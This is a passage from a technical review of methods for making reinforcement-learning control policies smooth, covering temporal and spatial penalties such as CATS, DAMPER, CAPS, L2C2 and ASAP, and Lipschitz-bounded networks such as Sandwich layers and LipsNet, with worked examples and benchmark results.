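Even where states overlap, L_S is an average over pairs, so a few pairs may still have very different actions. It also does not divide by the distance between the states, so it does not limit the policy's slope. The theorem compares only states that the policy visits, but sensor noise can produce combinations of readings that the machine never reaches, such as a joint position that does not fit its measured velocity.

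The argument therefore depends heavily on the experiments. Ahn and colleagues recorded 10,000 episodes for each policy and chose 20,000 transitions. For each transition, they found the ones in other episodes with the most similar next states and compared the actions taken at the corresponding current states. With the four nearest neighbours, the estimate of L_S fell from 0.384 under plain PPO to 0.006 under CATS on Hopper, and from 0.535 to 0.038 on Walker. Larger neighbourhoods gave similar results. The estimate does not correct for the range of actions a policy uses, so a policy that simply used a narrower range would also score lower.

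A more direct test adds noise to the observations and measures how much the output changes. By this measure, CATS was about as insensitive as several methods with explicit spatial penalties, except with SAC on LunarLander. The overlap assumption therefore seems to hold reasonably well in most of the tested tasks. Adding random noise to s′ inside the penalty reduced sensitivity further on LunarLander and Pendulum but also reduced performance.

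### Temporal and spatial penalties at equal smoothness

Ahn and colleagues compared the two kinds of penalty by training CAPS with only its temporal term, CAPS with only its spatial term, and LipsNet++, a network design trained with a penalty on its own Jacobian. They raised each method's penalty weight until its smoothness score came within 10% of each target (0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8), then compared returns. They did this on Hopper and Walker, using both PPO and SAC for each task.

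Returns were similar at moderate smoothness, but the temporal penalty preserved substantially more of the return than the other method as the target became stricter. Because the methods were compared at matched smoothness scores, less smoothing cannot explain the difference.

However, the comparison matched the policies on observations without noise, so the score reflected only temporal smoothness. A spatial penalty also limits how the policy responds to changes in the observation that this score does not measure. The comparison shows that a temporal penalty is the more efficient way to get smooth actions in a simulator without noise, but matching the policies under sensor noise could change the ranking.

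### Raising the weight during training

Strong smoothing needs a large weight, but a large weight from the start can prevent the policy from finding good behaviour at all. CATS therefore increases the weight linearly from zero to λ over training, so that it is (k/K)λ after k of K steps. De Cooman and colleagues had used a cruder version, leaving their penalty off for the first third of training.

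To isolate the effect of the schedule, Ahn and colleagues also trained policies with the weight fixed at λ/2, the average of the ramp, and at λ, its final value. Each cell shows the mean return over ten training runs, followed by the smoothness score.

| Task | No penalty | Fixed λ/2 | Fixed λ | Ramp from 0 to λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, Ant | 1411; 1.464 | 3024; 0.163 | 2973; 0.124 | 2973; 0.127 |
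| PPO, Hopper | 2658; 1.162 | 2784; 0.266 | 2664; 0.211 | 3002; 0.222 |
| PPO, Walker | 3510; 1.682 | 3777; 0.459 | 3188; 0.342 | 4071; 0.407 |
| SAC, Ant | 3656; 2.286 | 3129; 0.532 | 2572; 0.290 | 4251; 0.557 |
| SAC, Hopper | 2656; 1.507 | 2807; 0.314 | 2893; 0.262 | 3046; 0.259 |
| SAC, Walker | 4189; 1.268 | 4465; 0.433 | 4362; 0.398 | 4714; 0.419 |

The ramp gave the highest return in five of the six cases, and it was smoother than the fixed weight of λ/2 in five. The clearest result is SAC on Ant, where the ramp and the fixed weight of λ/2 gave similar smoothness, but the ramp returned about 1,100 more and was the only schedule that did not fall below unpenalized SAC. In the other four cases where the ramp came first, its 95% confidence interval for the return overlaps those of the fixed weights, so the evidence there is that the differences consistently favor the ramp.

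Ahn and colleagues suggest that late updates influence the final policy most, so a penalty concentrated near the end smooths the policy more for the same average weight. Learning the task first may also reduce the conflict between the two objectives. In PPO, policies trained with the ramp were less sensitive to observation noise than those trained with the fixed weight of λ/2, by 25% on Ant, 19% on Hopper and 4% on Walker at one of the noise levels they tested.

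### Giving the return gradient priority

A schedule changes the weight over time but does not adapt it to individual updates. In some updates the smoothing gradient may be too weak to matter, and in others it may oppose the return gradient and outweigh it. *DAMPER* (Ko, Goo and Hong, 2026) also penalizes the squared first difference, but adjusts the smoothing gradient at each update.

The training program computes two gradients separately: g_R for the base algorithm's actor loss and g_T for the smoothness penalty. If the two conflict, meaning that g_R · g_T is negative, the program removes the part of g_T that opposes g_R:

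g̃_T = g_T − (g_R · g_T / ‖g_R‖²) g_R

If they agree, g̃_T is simply g_T. The program never alters g_R. It then scales the smoothing part and adds it:

g = g_R + (‖g_R‖ / ‖g_T‖) q^(1−η) g̃_T, with q = min(‖g_T‖ / ‖g_R‖, 1)

The setting η lies between 0 and 1. At η = 0, a smoothing gradient larger than the return gradient shrinks to match its size, and a smaller one stays the same. At η = 1, a smaller one grows to match the return gradient too. The scaling uses the length of g_T before the conflicting component is removed, so a conflicting gradient ends up shorter.

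Suppose g_R = (1, 0) and g_T = (−3, 4). Adding them with equal weights gives (−2, 4), which reverses progress on the return. DAMPER removes the −3, scales the 4 down to 0.8 and adds the result to g_R, giving (1, 0.8). This update makes the same immediate progress on the actor loss as it would without smoothing. With a weaker g_T = (−0.3, 0.4), the result is (1, 0.4) at η = 0 and (1, 0.8) at η = 1.

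Ko and colleagues prove that a small enough step in this direction always lowers the actor loss. The proof covers a single step, with the critic and the batch of data held fixed. Its guarantee therefore applies to the critic's estimate of the return, which may be wrong, and not to the return that the policy collects after many updates.

Ko and colleagues tested DAMPER on six tasks with TD3 and SAC, with five training runs each. DAMPER lowered the smoothness score (lower is smoother) in all 12 combinations of task and algorithm, and had the lowest score of all the compared methods in eight. With TD3 on Hopper, the score fell from 3.061 to 0.240, but the return fell by 15%, from 3,604 to 3,078. On Walker, the return fell by 7% with TD3 and 8% with SAC. On LunarLander, smoothness and return improved with both algorithms.

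Removing the conflicting part was still essential on Hopper. When Ko and colleagues added the scaled smoothing gradient without removing that part, the return collapsed to 317, although the smoothness score was nearly perfect at 0.053. Removing the part of g_T along g_R at every update, even when the two gradients agreed, did not affect Hopper, but it lowered the mean return on Walker from 4,275 to 3,525 and made returns vary far more between runs.

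Ko and colleagues also trained TD3 with the same penalty at 20 fixed weights from 0.05 to 1.0. DAMPER was smoother than every fixed weight on five of the six tasks. On Hopper, the smoothest fixed weight was 0.8, with a score of 0.714 and a return of 3,338. It was much rougher than DAMPER but had a higher return, so the better choice depends on how much smoothness the machine needs.

The fixed weights did well against more elaborate methods. On Ant, a weight of 0.75 gave a higher return and a lower smoothness score than all five of these methods, including CAPS, Grad-CAPS and ASAP. On Hopper, a weight of 0.8 gave smoother actions than all five and a higher return than four of them. CAPS had used a temporal weight of only 0.1 on both tasks. The first difference may not distinguish a ramp from a zigzag, but these results suggest that the penalty's weight has often mattered more than this flaw.

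This comparison favours the fixed weights somewhat, because Ko and colleagues picked the best of 20 after seeing the results and took the other methods' settings from earlier work. DAMPER had a similar advantage, since η varied by task, from 0 for Ant with both algorithms and Hopper with SAC to 0.8 or 1 elsewhere. The fixed weight that gave the smoothest actions was at least 0.8 on every task, near the top of the tested range. Larger weights, or a ramp like the one in CATS, might therefore have narrowed DAMPER's lead.

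## Penalizing different actions in nearby states

A temporal penalty compares actions only along the path that the machine takes. A spatial penalty pairs each visited state s with a nearby state s̃ and penalizes the difference between the policy's outputs in the two:

L_S = D(π(s), π(s̃))

where D is a measure of distance between actions, or between probability distributions over actions. For a small shift δ = s̃ − s, the action changes by about Jδ, where J is the policy Jacobian. The penalty therefore flattens the policy only in the directions in which the method places s̃.

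For the earlier policy with J = (0.1, 5), a shift of 0.01 in the first observed quantity changes the action by 0.001, and the same shift in the second changes it by 0.05. If the neighbours differ from s almost entirely in the first quantity, the penalty stays close to zero and the steep slope in the second remains.

### Random neighbours

CAPS draws s̃ from a normal distribution centred on s with standard deviation σ, and D is the Euclidean distance between the two actions. Every direction is equally likely. Over many draws, the root-mean-square difference between the actions is about

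σ √(sum of the squared entries of J)

so the steepest entries dominate. With J = (0.1, 5) and σ = 0.1, the difference is 0.5.

As long as the policy is close to linear over a distance σ, doubling σ has the same effect as doubling the weight λ_S. A larger σ also makes the penalty respond to changes in the policy farther from the current state. In the tracking problem, suppose the policy switches between −1 and +1 at zero and the gap is 0.5. With σ = 0.1, a sampled neighbour almost never lies on the other side of zero, so the penalty is negligible. With σ = 0.5, about 16% of the neighbours do, and the average penalty is 0.32. The smaller σ therefore penalizes the switch only very near zero, while the larger one penalizes it over a wide region.

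Mysore and colleagues sensibly recommend basing σ on the expected measurement noise or tolerance, but a single value is hard to choose when the observation mixes units. A shift of 0.1 is trivial for a joint speed of 10 radians per second but large for a joint angle of 0.2 radians. The typical distance to the neighbouring state also grows with the square root of the number of observed quantities, so at σ = 0.2 it is 0.28 for two quantities and 0.66 for Hopper's 11.

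On the drone, the spatial term alone gave a smoothness score of 0.000021 in simulation, as low as the two CAPS terms together. In flight, the score was 0.00037, about a third of the score with the temporal term alone. But the score rose 18-fold from simulation to flight, almost as much as with the temporal term (20-fold), so the spatial term made the controller smoother on hardware without making it much less sensitive to the move from simulation. The spatial term also pushed the motor signals into distinct bands.

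An unsuitable σ can ruin training. *L2C2* (Kobayashi, 2022) tested CAPS on four simulated tasks with 18 random seeds and σ = 0.2, the value in CAPS's official code. On Ant, the average change between consecutive actions fell from 0.635 to 0.002 and the return fell from 2,724 to 911, as the policy had almost stopped reacting to the state. The same happened on the other three tasks.

Kobayashi attributes the collapse to excessive smoothing over the whole state space, and concedes that better settings might have avoided it. The settings do look wrong, because the observation noise in these tasks had a scale of 0.01 or 0.001, and σ was 20 to 200 times as large as the noise it should have matched. The result is weak evidence about how a well-tuned CAPS performs, but it shows how much the method depends on σ, which has to be chosen separately for each task.

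### Neighbours scaled to the last movement

Kobayashi's own method, the locally Lipschitz continuous constraint (L2C2), takes the scale from the data. For a recorded transition from s to s′, each component i of the neighbour is

s̃_i = s_i + u_i (s′_i − s_i)

where each u_i is an independent random number between −1 and 1. The neighbours fill a box with s at its centre and s′ at one corner. If an angle moved by 0.01 and a speed by 2 during the step, the box extends 0.01 either way in angle and 2 either way in speed. Differences in units no longer matter, and one penalty covers both the direction of travel and the directions around it.

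The box has no width in a component that did not change. If the observation includes a target that stays fixed through an episode and the simulator adds no noise, L2C2 does not smooth the policy's response to the target. That is useful if the controller must react sharply to a new target, but harmful if the target reading later becomes noisy. Kobayashi trained with noisy observations, which give the box some width in every component.

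L2C2 also divides the penalty by the distance to the neighbour, as the definition of a Lipschitz constant suggests. With ‖u‖ as the largest |u_i|, the weight on the penalty is

w = λ / (‖u‖ + ν)

where λ and the small constant ν are set so that w runs from 1.0 at s itself to 0.01 at the edge of the box. Kobayashi's intention was to smooth strongly close to s and leave the policy free further away. For a policy that is linear across the box, the effect is the reverse. D is a squared quantity, so a neighbour a tenth of the way to the edge has a D a hundred times smaller, while its weight is only about nine times larger. The near neighbour dominates only if the policy jumps close to s.

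For D, Kobayashi chose the squared Hellinger distance between the two action distributions:

D = ½ ∫ (√π(a|s) − √π(a|s̃))² da

It is 0 when the distributions coincide and 1 when they do not overlap. The training program estimates the integral from a sampled action.

A second penalty, ½(V(s) − V(s̃))² with a tenth of the weight, smooths the value function V. If the estimated value changes sharply between nearby states, so do the targets that train the policy. Removing this penalty in the same experiments changed little. The return went from 694 to 707 on the swing-up task, from 15.4 to 15.8 on Reacher, from 2,092 to 1,999 on Hopper and from 2,763 to 2,690 on Ant, well within the variation between runs. Kobayashi suggests that other parts of the algorithm, such as a slowly updated copy of the value network, had already stabilized the targets. When he made that copy update faster on the swing-up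 task, the score was 376 with the penalty and apparently 284 without it, though the published sentence gives the same setting for both figures.

Compared with no regularization, L2C2 maintained or raised the return but made actions only modestly smoother. The change between consecutive actions fell by 11% on the swing-up task, 27% on Reacher and 16% on Ant. It rose by 11% on Hopper, though the robot had learned a better way to move and the return was a third higher. Some Ant runs learned late or failed, which Kobayashi attributes to reduced exploration.

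### Three faults in L2C2 and their repairs

Other researchers also found that L2C2 smoothed too little, and many turned to a simpler version that uses one random number u for all components, a constant weight and the squared difference between the mean actions. Studies of humanoid robots and drone racing have adopted it. This version is nearly a temporal penalty, despite its spatial name, because a single u puts every neighbour on the line through s and s′. To first order, the penalty is u²‖J(s′ − s)‖², which is the squared temporal penalty multiplied by a random factor that averages one third.

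In *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing*, Kobayashi and Naoto Yamanaka trace the weakness of the original L2C2 to three implementation details. They call the corrected version L2C2-v2.

When the state has many components, almost every neighbour receives a weight near the minimum. This is because the weight depends on the largest of the |u_i|, and at least one of them is nearly always close to 1. For Hopper's 11 components, the largest averages 0.92 and falls below 0.5 only once in about 2,000 draws.

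The repair raises the distance to a power, giving w = λ / (‖u‖^η + ν). The exponent η grows in proportion to the number of components, which makes the distribution of weights the same in any number of dimensions. Kobayashi and Yamanaka choose η so that the average weight is roughly the geometric mean of its two limits. In their experiments the limits are 0.0001 and 0.01, so the intended average is 0.001. However, they drop ν in the derivation. Integrating the full formula numerically with these limits gives an average of about 0.0004, which is less than half of what they intended but well above the 0.00011 that the original formula gives on Hopper.

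**The Hellinger distance saturates.** Once two action distributions barely overlap, moving them further apart hardly changes D, so the gradient almost vanishes where the policy is roughest. L2C2-v2 uses the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which has no upper limit. The table compares the two for a single action with a normal distribution of fixed standard deviation. It measures the gap between the means in standard deviations and gives the gradients with respect to that gap.

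| Gap between mean actions | Squared Hellinger distance | Its gradient | KL divergence | Its gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.30 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 0.86 | 0.14 | 8 | 4 |
| 6 | 0.99 | 0.02 | 18 | 6 |

If the policy becomes less random during training, the same gap in action amounts to more units of spread, and the Hellinger penalty fades.

Estimating the KL divergence from one sampled action creates a new problem. The divergence between distributions p and q is the average of ln(p/q) over actions drawn from p. That average is never negative, but a single sample can be. Kobayashi and Yamanaka therefore use

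ln(p/q) + q/p − 1

The added term averages zero, so it doesn't change the expected value, and the sum is never negative on any sample. With q/p = 2, the plain estimate is −0.69 and the extended one is 0.31.

The KL divergence also depends on the order of its arguments. Taking p as the distribution at the neighbour and q as the one at s encourages the policy at s to cover the actions it takes in nearby states. The reversed order also worked, but less well.

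**Averaging neglects the worst samples.** A Lipschitz constant is a maximum, while L2C2 minimizes a mean, which gives as much attention to states where the policy is already smooth as to states where it is not. L2C2-v2 replaces the mean over a batch with

L = T ln Σ exp(w_i D_i / T)

where T is the batch's mean penalty. Suppose four samples have penalties of 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, so that T = 0.3. In an ordinary mean, each penalty contributes a quarter of its own gradient. Under the new formula the worst sample has 83% of the total weight and the others about 6% each. The method still draws a single random neighbour for each state, so it emphasizes the worst pair in the batch, which may be far less steep than the worst neighbour of any one state.

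To test the repairs, Kobayashi and Yamanaka trained policies under 12 conditions on three tasks with two actor-critic algorithms, using 20 random seeds per condition. The tasks were a double pendulum, Hopper with an increased effort penalty, and a swimming robot with 15 segments. The conditions included the original method with one repair added and the new method with one repair removed. They tested every policy for 100 episodes with observation noise of standard deviation 0.01.

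The complete method produced smoother policies than training without regularization in all six combinations of task and algorithm, and higher returns in all but one, Hopper with the SAC-based algorithm. The original method brought almost no benefit. Adding just one of the fixes to it did not help significantly, and removing one from the complete method made the results clearly worse. The new weights mattered least, which is consistent with their being only modestly larger, and replacing the mean mattered more. Going back to the Hellinger distance caused the worst failure, on the swimmer task.

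The repairs also make the penalty stronger, which complicates this comparison. For two slightly different distributions, the KL divergence is already about four times the squared Hellinger distance, so equal weights do not produce equal smoothing. When Kobayashi and Yamanaka varied the weights in a separate test with SAC on Ant, this had little effect on the original L2C2, while L2C2-v2 became steadily smoother and lost return as its weights grew. A larger weight would therefore probably not have fixed the original.

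Their explanation of L2C2's earlier success is less convincing. They suggest that the good results in previous studies came indirectly, from smoothing the value function, but in the 2022 experiments, removing the value penalty left the actions at least as smooth on all four tasks and slightly smoother on Hopper.

### Neighbours reached from the same previous state

Both CAPS and L2C2 generate artificial neighbouring states. The agent never visits many of these states, and Kwak and Hwang attribute lost performance to this mismatch. Their method, ASAP, defines the neighbours of s_t as the other states that could have followed the same previous state s_{t−1}.

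They prove that these neighbours lie close together. Suppose random noise ξ of size at most b affects each transition, and changing the noise by one unit moves the next state by at most K. Two possible noise values differ by at most 2b, so two possible next states differ by at most 2Kb.

The penalty is the squared difference between the action in s_t and the average action over all its neighbours. Since the data usually contain just one successor for each recorded state, the program cannot compute that average directly. Kwak and Hwang instead add a second output to the policy network, a prediction head π_P, which receives s_{t−1} and predicts the next action. Two losses train the two outputs:

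L_P = ‖π_P(s_{t−1}) − π(s_t)‖², which adjusts only the prediction

L_S = ‖π(s_t) − π_P(s_{t−1})‖², which adjusts only the action

The first loss, L_P, moves the prediction toward the average action, because the average minimizes the expected squared error. The second, L_S, moves each action toward that prediction. If two equally likely successor states have actions 0.4 and 0.6, the prediction settles at 0.5, and L_S moves both actions toward it. Because the losses are separate, they can have different weights. The average action also shifts as the policy changes, so the prediction has to keep adjusting. For PPO, Kwak and Hwang suggest a smaller weight on L_P and more parallel simulations.

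ASAP's effect is close to the one Ahn and colleagues proved for the temporal penalty, except that the states involved share a previous state instead of a next state. It has a similar weakness. In a simulator without randomness, the noise bound b is zero, and s_{t−1} and a_{t−1} determine the next state. Most of the variety in next states must then come from exploration, which makes a_{t−1} random. The proof doesn't cover this source because it holds a_{t−1} fixed. An inaccurate prediction can also smooth the policy, because the prediction head may be unable to follow rapid changes in the action.

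In practice, the term reduces oscillation. To isolate its effect, Kwak and Hwang fine-tuned finished SAC policies toward a predictor they had trained on a fixed dataset. The smoothness score, where lower is smoother, fell by an average of 15% over four tasks, with no clear change in return. It fell from 0.857 to 0.712 on Hopper and from 0.836 to 0.715 on Walker.

They also compared three spatial terms in PPO, each combined with the same second-order temporal term. Each cell gives the mean return, then the smoothness score.

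| Spatial term | Hopper | Walker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2963; 0.241 | 2659; 0.541 |
| CAPS | 2264; 0.201 | 2303; 0.467 |
| L2C2 | 2925; 0.227 | 2500; 0.519 |
| ASAP | 2691; 0.179 | 3128; 0.345 |

ASAP gave the smoothest actions on both tasks. Kwak and Hwang describe its return as stably maintained, which is true for Walker, but on Hopper it fell by 9%. Returns varied widely between runs, with standard deviations from 690 to 1,176, so only the differences in smoothness are reasonably firm. The results are consistent with how each method chooses neighbouring states. CAPS, which smooths in every direction, lost return on both tasks, and the original L2C2 had little effect on return or smoothness.

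Training only on reachable states may be a drawback outside the simulator. Noisy or faulty sensors produce the kind of unreachable readings that ASAP leaves out, so its training data don't directly constrain how the policy responds to them. Kwak and Hwang mention a different limitation, that strong noise in the transitions widens the neighbourhood and may weaken the local constraint.

### The worst neighbour

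A random neighbour seldom lies in the direction in which the policy is steepest. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, search for that direction instead. Their Smooth Regularized Reinforcement Learning (SR²L) penalizes

R = E max D(π(s), π(s̃))

where the maximum runs over all s̃ within a distance ε of s, and E averages over the states that the policy visits. For a deterministic policy, D is the squared distance between the two actions. For a randomized policy, it is Jeffrey's divergence, the average of the KL divergences in the two directions, which treats s and s̃ alike. If the action distributions are normal with the same spread, it is proportional to the squared distance between the mean actions divided by the squared spread. The same difference in mean action therefore costs more once the policy has become less random.

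No formula gives the maximum for a neural network, so the program searches for it:

1. Start from a random shift δ inside the ball of radius ε. At δ = 0 the two actions are equal and the gradient of D is zero, so a search from there would never move.
2. Change δ in the direction in which D(π(s), π(s + δ)) rises fastest.
3. If δ has left the ball, move it back to the nearest point inside.
4. After ten rounds of steps 2 and 3, hold s + δ fixed and adjust the policy's weights to reduce D.

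Ten steps may not reach the true maximum of D, which may have several peaks, so the penalty can underestimate how steep the policy is. The steps may also be too small. Shen and colleagues set the step size to 0.2ε, and their pseudocode multiplies it by the raw gradient. For ε = 0.001 and a policy with a slope of 5, ten such steps would lengthen the part of δ that changes the action by only about 10%, leaving the result close to a random neighbour. Scaling the gradient to a fixed length before each step would solve this, but the pseudocode does not include this scaling.

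*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) lists two other ways to handle the maximum. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to the gradient steps, which helps the search escape local maxima. Convex relaxation replaces the network with a simpler bound to compute an upper limit on D over the whole ball. The paper also notes that two groups proposed this regularizer independently, one to obtain smooth policies and the other to limit the damage an adversary can do.

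Shen and colleagues built three versions. TRPO-SR adds the penalty to Trust Region Policy Optimization (TRPO), a forerunner of PPO. DDPG-SR-A adds it to the actor's loss in DDPG. DDPG-SR-C leaves the actor's loss alone and smooths the critic, with the penalty

max (Q(s, a) − Q(s̃, a))²

in which the action stays the same. They expect a smooth critic to produce a smooth policy, but the connection is loose. Suppose Q(s, a) = −c(a − ks)², so that the best action is ks and the ideal policy has slope k. At the best action, shifting the state by ε changes Q by only ck²ε². Making c smaller reduces the penalty as far as one likes, while the slope of the policy stays at k.

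Shen and colleagues mainly wanted to learn from less data, and argued that penalizing rough policies shrinks the space the algorithm has to search. They trained ten policies per task and algorithm, each for 500 iterations of 1,000 steps. On Swimmer, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Ant, TRPO-SR reached a higher mean reward than TRPO and varied less between runs. The gain came mostly from improvement in the worst runs on Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and in the best runs on Ant. Both regularized versions of DDPG also improved on plain DDPG.

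These results are now dated. Shen and colleagues searched for good values of ε and the penalty weight but kept the base algorithms at their default settings, which favours the regularized versions. PPO, TD3 and SAC have also largely replaced TRPO and DDPG. With tuned versions of PPO and SAC, later smoothness penalties have lowered the return about as often as they have raised it.

The SR²L experiments measured reward, including under random and adversarial disturbances to the observations, but not whether the method made actions smoother. Mysore and colleagues pointed this out in the CAPS paper. They could not obtain the code for a direct comparison, but they expected SR²L to behave much like the spatial term in CAPS, which was not enough by itself on the drone.

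### What each method costs

These penalties apply only during training, so they do not slow the trained controller, but they can lengthen training considerably. Ahn and colleagues timed PPO on Walker and found that CATS, which has no spatial penalty, added 19.8% to training time, while the five other smoothness methods they tested added 28.6% to 83.5%. They did not test SR²L, whose ten search steps each require a forward and a backward pass through the policy network.

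| Method | Nearby state | Distance between policies | Averaging | Main extra cost of the spatial term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAPS | Normal sample around s, width σ | Euclidean distance between actions | Mean | One more policy evaluation per state |
| L2C2 | Random point in a box set by the last movement | Squared Hellinger distance, divided by distance in state | Mean | One more evaluation each of the policy and the value function |
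| Simplified L2C2 | Random point on the line through s and s′ | Squared difference between mean actions | Mean | One more policy evaluation |
| L2C2-v2 | As L2C2 | KL divergence, with reshaped weights | Tilted toward the largest penalties in the batch | As L2C2; the value penalty is optional |
| ASAP | Other possible successors of s_{t−1} | Squared difference from the predicted action | Mean | A prediction head and its loss |
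| SR²L | Worst point found within ε of s | Squared difference between actions, or Jeffrey's divergence | Maximum over neighbours, mean over states | Ten gradient steps per state |

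## Limiting the slope of the policy and value networks

The spatial penalties estimate how steep a policy is by comparing its actions in two nearby states. Other methods act on the slope directly, through the network's weights or its Jacobian. Some build a network whose slope cannot exceed a chosen Lipschitz constant on any input, regardless of training. Others add the size of a derivative to the training loss, which makes the policy flatter in the states the agent visits but does not guarantee that it is flat elsewhere.

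Engineers want a guaranteed bound mainly so they can use it in proofs. *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021) trains a network to make a robot follow a reference model, and describes a known Lipschitz constant as critical for guaranteeing that such a system is stable.

### Bounding each layer

A standard network alternates linear layers, which multiply their input by a weight matrix W and add a constant, with activation functions such as ReLU and tanh. Neither of these activations has a slope above 1. The spectral norm ‖W‖, which is the matrix's largest singular value, is the most that a linear layer can stretch a change in its input. A change therefore grows by a factor of at most ‖W₁‖ in the first layer, ‖W₂‖ in the second, and so on. For L layers, the Lipschitz constant K satisfies

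K ≤ ‖W_L‖ × … × ‖W₂‖ × ‖W₁‖

Spectral normalization divides every weight matrix by its spectral norm, so that each has a spectral norm of 1. Multiplying the network's output by γ then gives a Lipschitz constant of at most γ.

*TACO* (2025), on acrobatic quadrotor flight, uses a milder version. After each update, the training program computes the largest singular value of every layer and scales a layer down only if that value exceeds a limit k. For a policy with L layers, the bound on the slope is k^L times the norms of the input and output scaling factors. With four layers, k = 2 allows a slope of 16 before scaling. Scaling can also increase the slope. If the program multiplies a sensor reading by 10 before the network and the output by 5 after it, a network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 can have a slope of 50 in physical units.

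The product bound is loose because it assumes that each layer most stretches the direction that the previous layer stretched most. Suppose one layer doubles its first signal and halves its second, and the next layer does the opposite. Each has a spectral norm of 2, so the product is 4, yet no change in the input grows. Spectral normalization would divide both layers by 2, leaving a slope of at most 1/4 although the limit is 1. With six layers alternating in this way, the bound is 64 before normalization, and the slope is at most 1/64 afterward.

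Computing a network's exact Lipschitz constant is impractical. Wang and Manchester (2023) note in *Direct Parameterization of Lipschitz-Bounded Deep Networks* that the problem is NP-hard even for a two-layer ReLU network, so no known algorithm is fast on every such network. They propose a tighter bound that an ordinary training program can enforce.

### Sandwich layers

Wang and Manchester's building block, the Sandwich layer, places an activation function σ between two linked weight matrices:

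g(x) = √2 AᵀΨ σ(√2 Ψ⁻¹Bx + b)

Here Ψ is a diagonal matrix of positive numbers, and A and B satisfy AAᵀ + BBᵀ = I. Such a layer never enlarges a change in its input, for the following reason:

1. Between any two inputs, the output of each activation changes by some fraction, from 0 to 1, of the change in what it receives. Let D be the diagonal matrix of these fractions. Ψ and Ψ⁻¹ cancel, so the layer's output changes by 2AᵀDB times the change in x.
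2. Write M = AᵀDB and S = AᵀDA. Because BBᵀ = I − AAᵀ, it follows that MMᵀ = AᵀD²A − S².
3. The entries of D lie between 0 and 1, so D² is never larger than D, and MMᵀ is at most S − S².
4. For any number s, s − s² is at most 1/4. The eigenvalues of MMᵀ are therefore at most 1/4, so M at most halves a change and 2M at most preserves it.

The argument bounds the two weight matrices together, so either one can have a spectral norm above 1 as long as the other compensates. A chain of Sandwich layers with a factor of √γ at each end has a Lipschitz constant of at most γ. The Cayley transform, which always produces an orthogonal matrix, gives A and B from unconstrained parameters, so ordinary gradient descent needs no correction after each update. Wang and Manchester show that the resulting guarantee matches the tightest known bounds from semidefinite programming, a much slower way to certify a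 trained network.

*On Robust Reinforcement Learning with Lipschitz-Bounded Policy Networks*, which Wang and Manchester co-wrote, tested Sandwich policies trained with PPO. On the pendulum swing-up task, the unconstrained policy scored −153 and a policy limited to γ = 4 scored −157. The limit visibly softened the sharp boundaries between full torque in one direction and full torque in the other, with almost no loss of reward. With a delay of 0.1 seconds (two time steps), the limited policy could still hold the pendulum upright, but the unconstrained one could not.

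In the one-dimensional tracking problem, a policy with a shallow slope tolerates delay better than a steep one. A policy that outputs K times the measured gap to the target closes the gap for any K between 0 and 2, provided the measurement is current. If the measurement is two steps old, K must stay below about 0.62, because a steeper slope makes the position oscillate with growing amplitude.

The limit can also be too strict. Performance dropped at γ = 3, and the researchers suggest that such flat networks cannot represent a good swing-up policy. Balancing also requires a minimum slope, because the control torque has to grow faster with the tilt than the gravitational torque does.

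The same researchers compared several layer types on the video game Pong. Pong has discrete actions and image observations, so the results apply to motor control only by analogy. In the table, "Cayley" refers to linear layers whose singular values all equal 1. Each cell gives the average final score over four networks, where 21 is a perfect win and −21 a complete loss, followed by the steepest slope that a gradient search found. An unconstrained network scored 20.1 and had a slope of 738.

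| Limit γ | Spectral normalization | Cayley | Sandwich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | −19.4; 2.8 | 17.8; 9.0 | 19.5; 6.9 |
| 20 | −18.7; 6.1 | 20.0; 16.6 | 20.2; 12.4 |
| 60 | 1.2; 24.7 | 20.6; 34.8 | 20.6; 28.0 |
| 100 | 14.8; 42.4 | 20.4; 47.0 | 20.2; 42.5 |

At γ = 10, the spectrally normalized networks used only 28% of the slope the limit allowed, compared with 69% for the Sandwich networks and 90% for the Cayley networks. The researchers conclude that spectral normalization confines training to a small set of very smooth policies, none of which plays well.

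However, excess smoothness cannot fully explain spectral normalization's poor results. With γ = 20, it produced networks with a slope of 6.1 that lost almost every point, while Sandwich networks with a slope of 6.9 won easily. Spectral normalization must therefore restrict the network in some other way or slow its training, and the researchers observed extremely slow learning at the higher limits. The slopes come from a search that can miss the steepest point, so the true slopes may differ more than these figures suggest. All the networks also used training settings chosen for the unconstrained one.

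### Dividing the output by its slope

A limit on every layer uses one number for the whole space of observations. Song, Duan and colleagues wanted the slope to adapt, and normalize the network as a whole. Song, Duan and colleagues (2023), in *LipsNet*, call the method Multi-dimensional Gradient Normalization. It takes an ordinary network f with Jacobian J_f and outputs

π(o) = K f(o) / (‖J_f(o)‖ + ε)

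where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. K is either one learned number or the output K(o) of a second network, which can permit a steep response in some states and a gentle one in others. The actor's loss includes an extra term λK², averaged over the batch if K depends on the observation. Without it, training could raise K as far as the return rewarded. The designer therefore sets the price of steepness, λ, and training chooses the limit.

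To see why K limits the slope, suppose f is a ReLU network. The network is piecewise linear, so it divides the observation space into regions and computes f(o) = Wo + b within each. Within a region, the Jacobian is the constant matrix W, so the output has slope KW/(‖W‖ + ε), whose norm is just under K.

This argument holds only if K is constant and both observations lie in the same region. Where two regions meet, f is continuous but its Jacobian is not. Suppose a network with a single input has slope 1 below o = 1 and slope 3 above it, with f(1) = 1. Ignoring ε, the normalized output approaches K from the left and K/3 from the right. Because of this jump, no finite Lipschitz constant holds across the boundary. *GraN GAN Piecewise Gradient Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Bhaskara, Aumentado-Armstrong and colleagues, 2022) presents a related normalization for networks that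 judge generated images, and claims only a "piecewise" guarantee.

In a wide network, these jumps are usually small because crossing a boundary typically switches one unit out of hundreds. The relative size of a jump depends on how much that unit changes ‖J_f‖. The jumps may matter little for everyday jitter, but they rule out a worst-case guarantee.

Smooth activations remove the jumps, but the slope can still exceed K. For example, f(o) = tanh(o) flattens as o moves away from 0, so dividing by its slope makes the output steeper. With K = 1, and again ignoring ε, the output is ½ sinh(2o), whose slope is 1 at o = 0, 3.8 at o = 1 and 27 at o = 2. If K varies with o, the slope also includes the term (f/‖J_f‖) ∂K/∂o, which a penalty on the size of K does not control. LipsNet therefore limits the slope reliably within a linear region but only loosely over longer distances.

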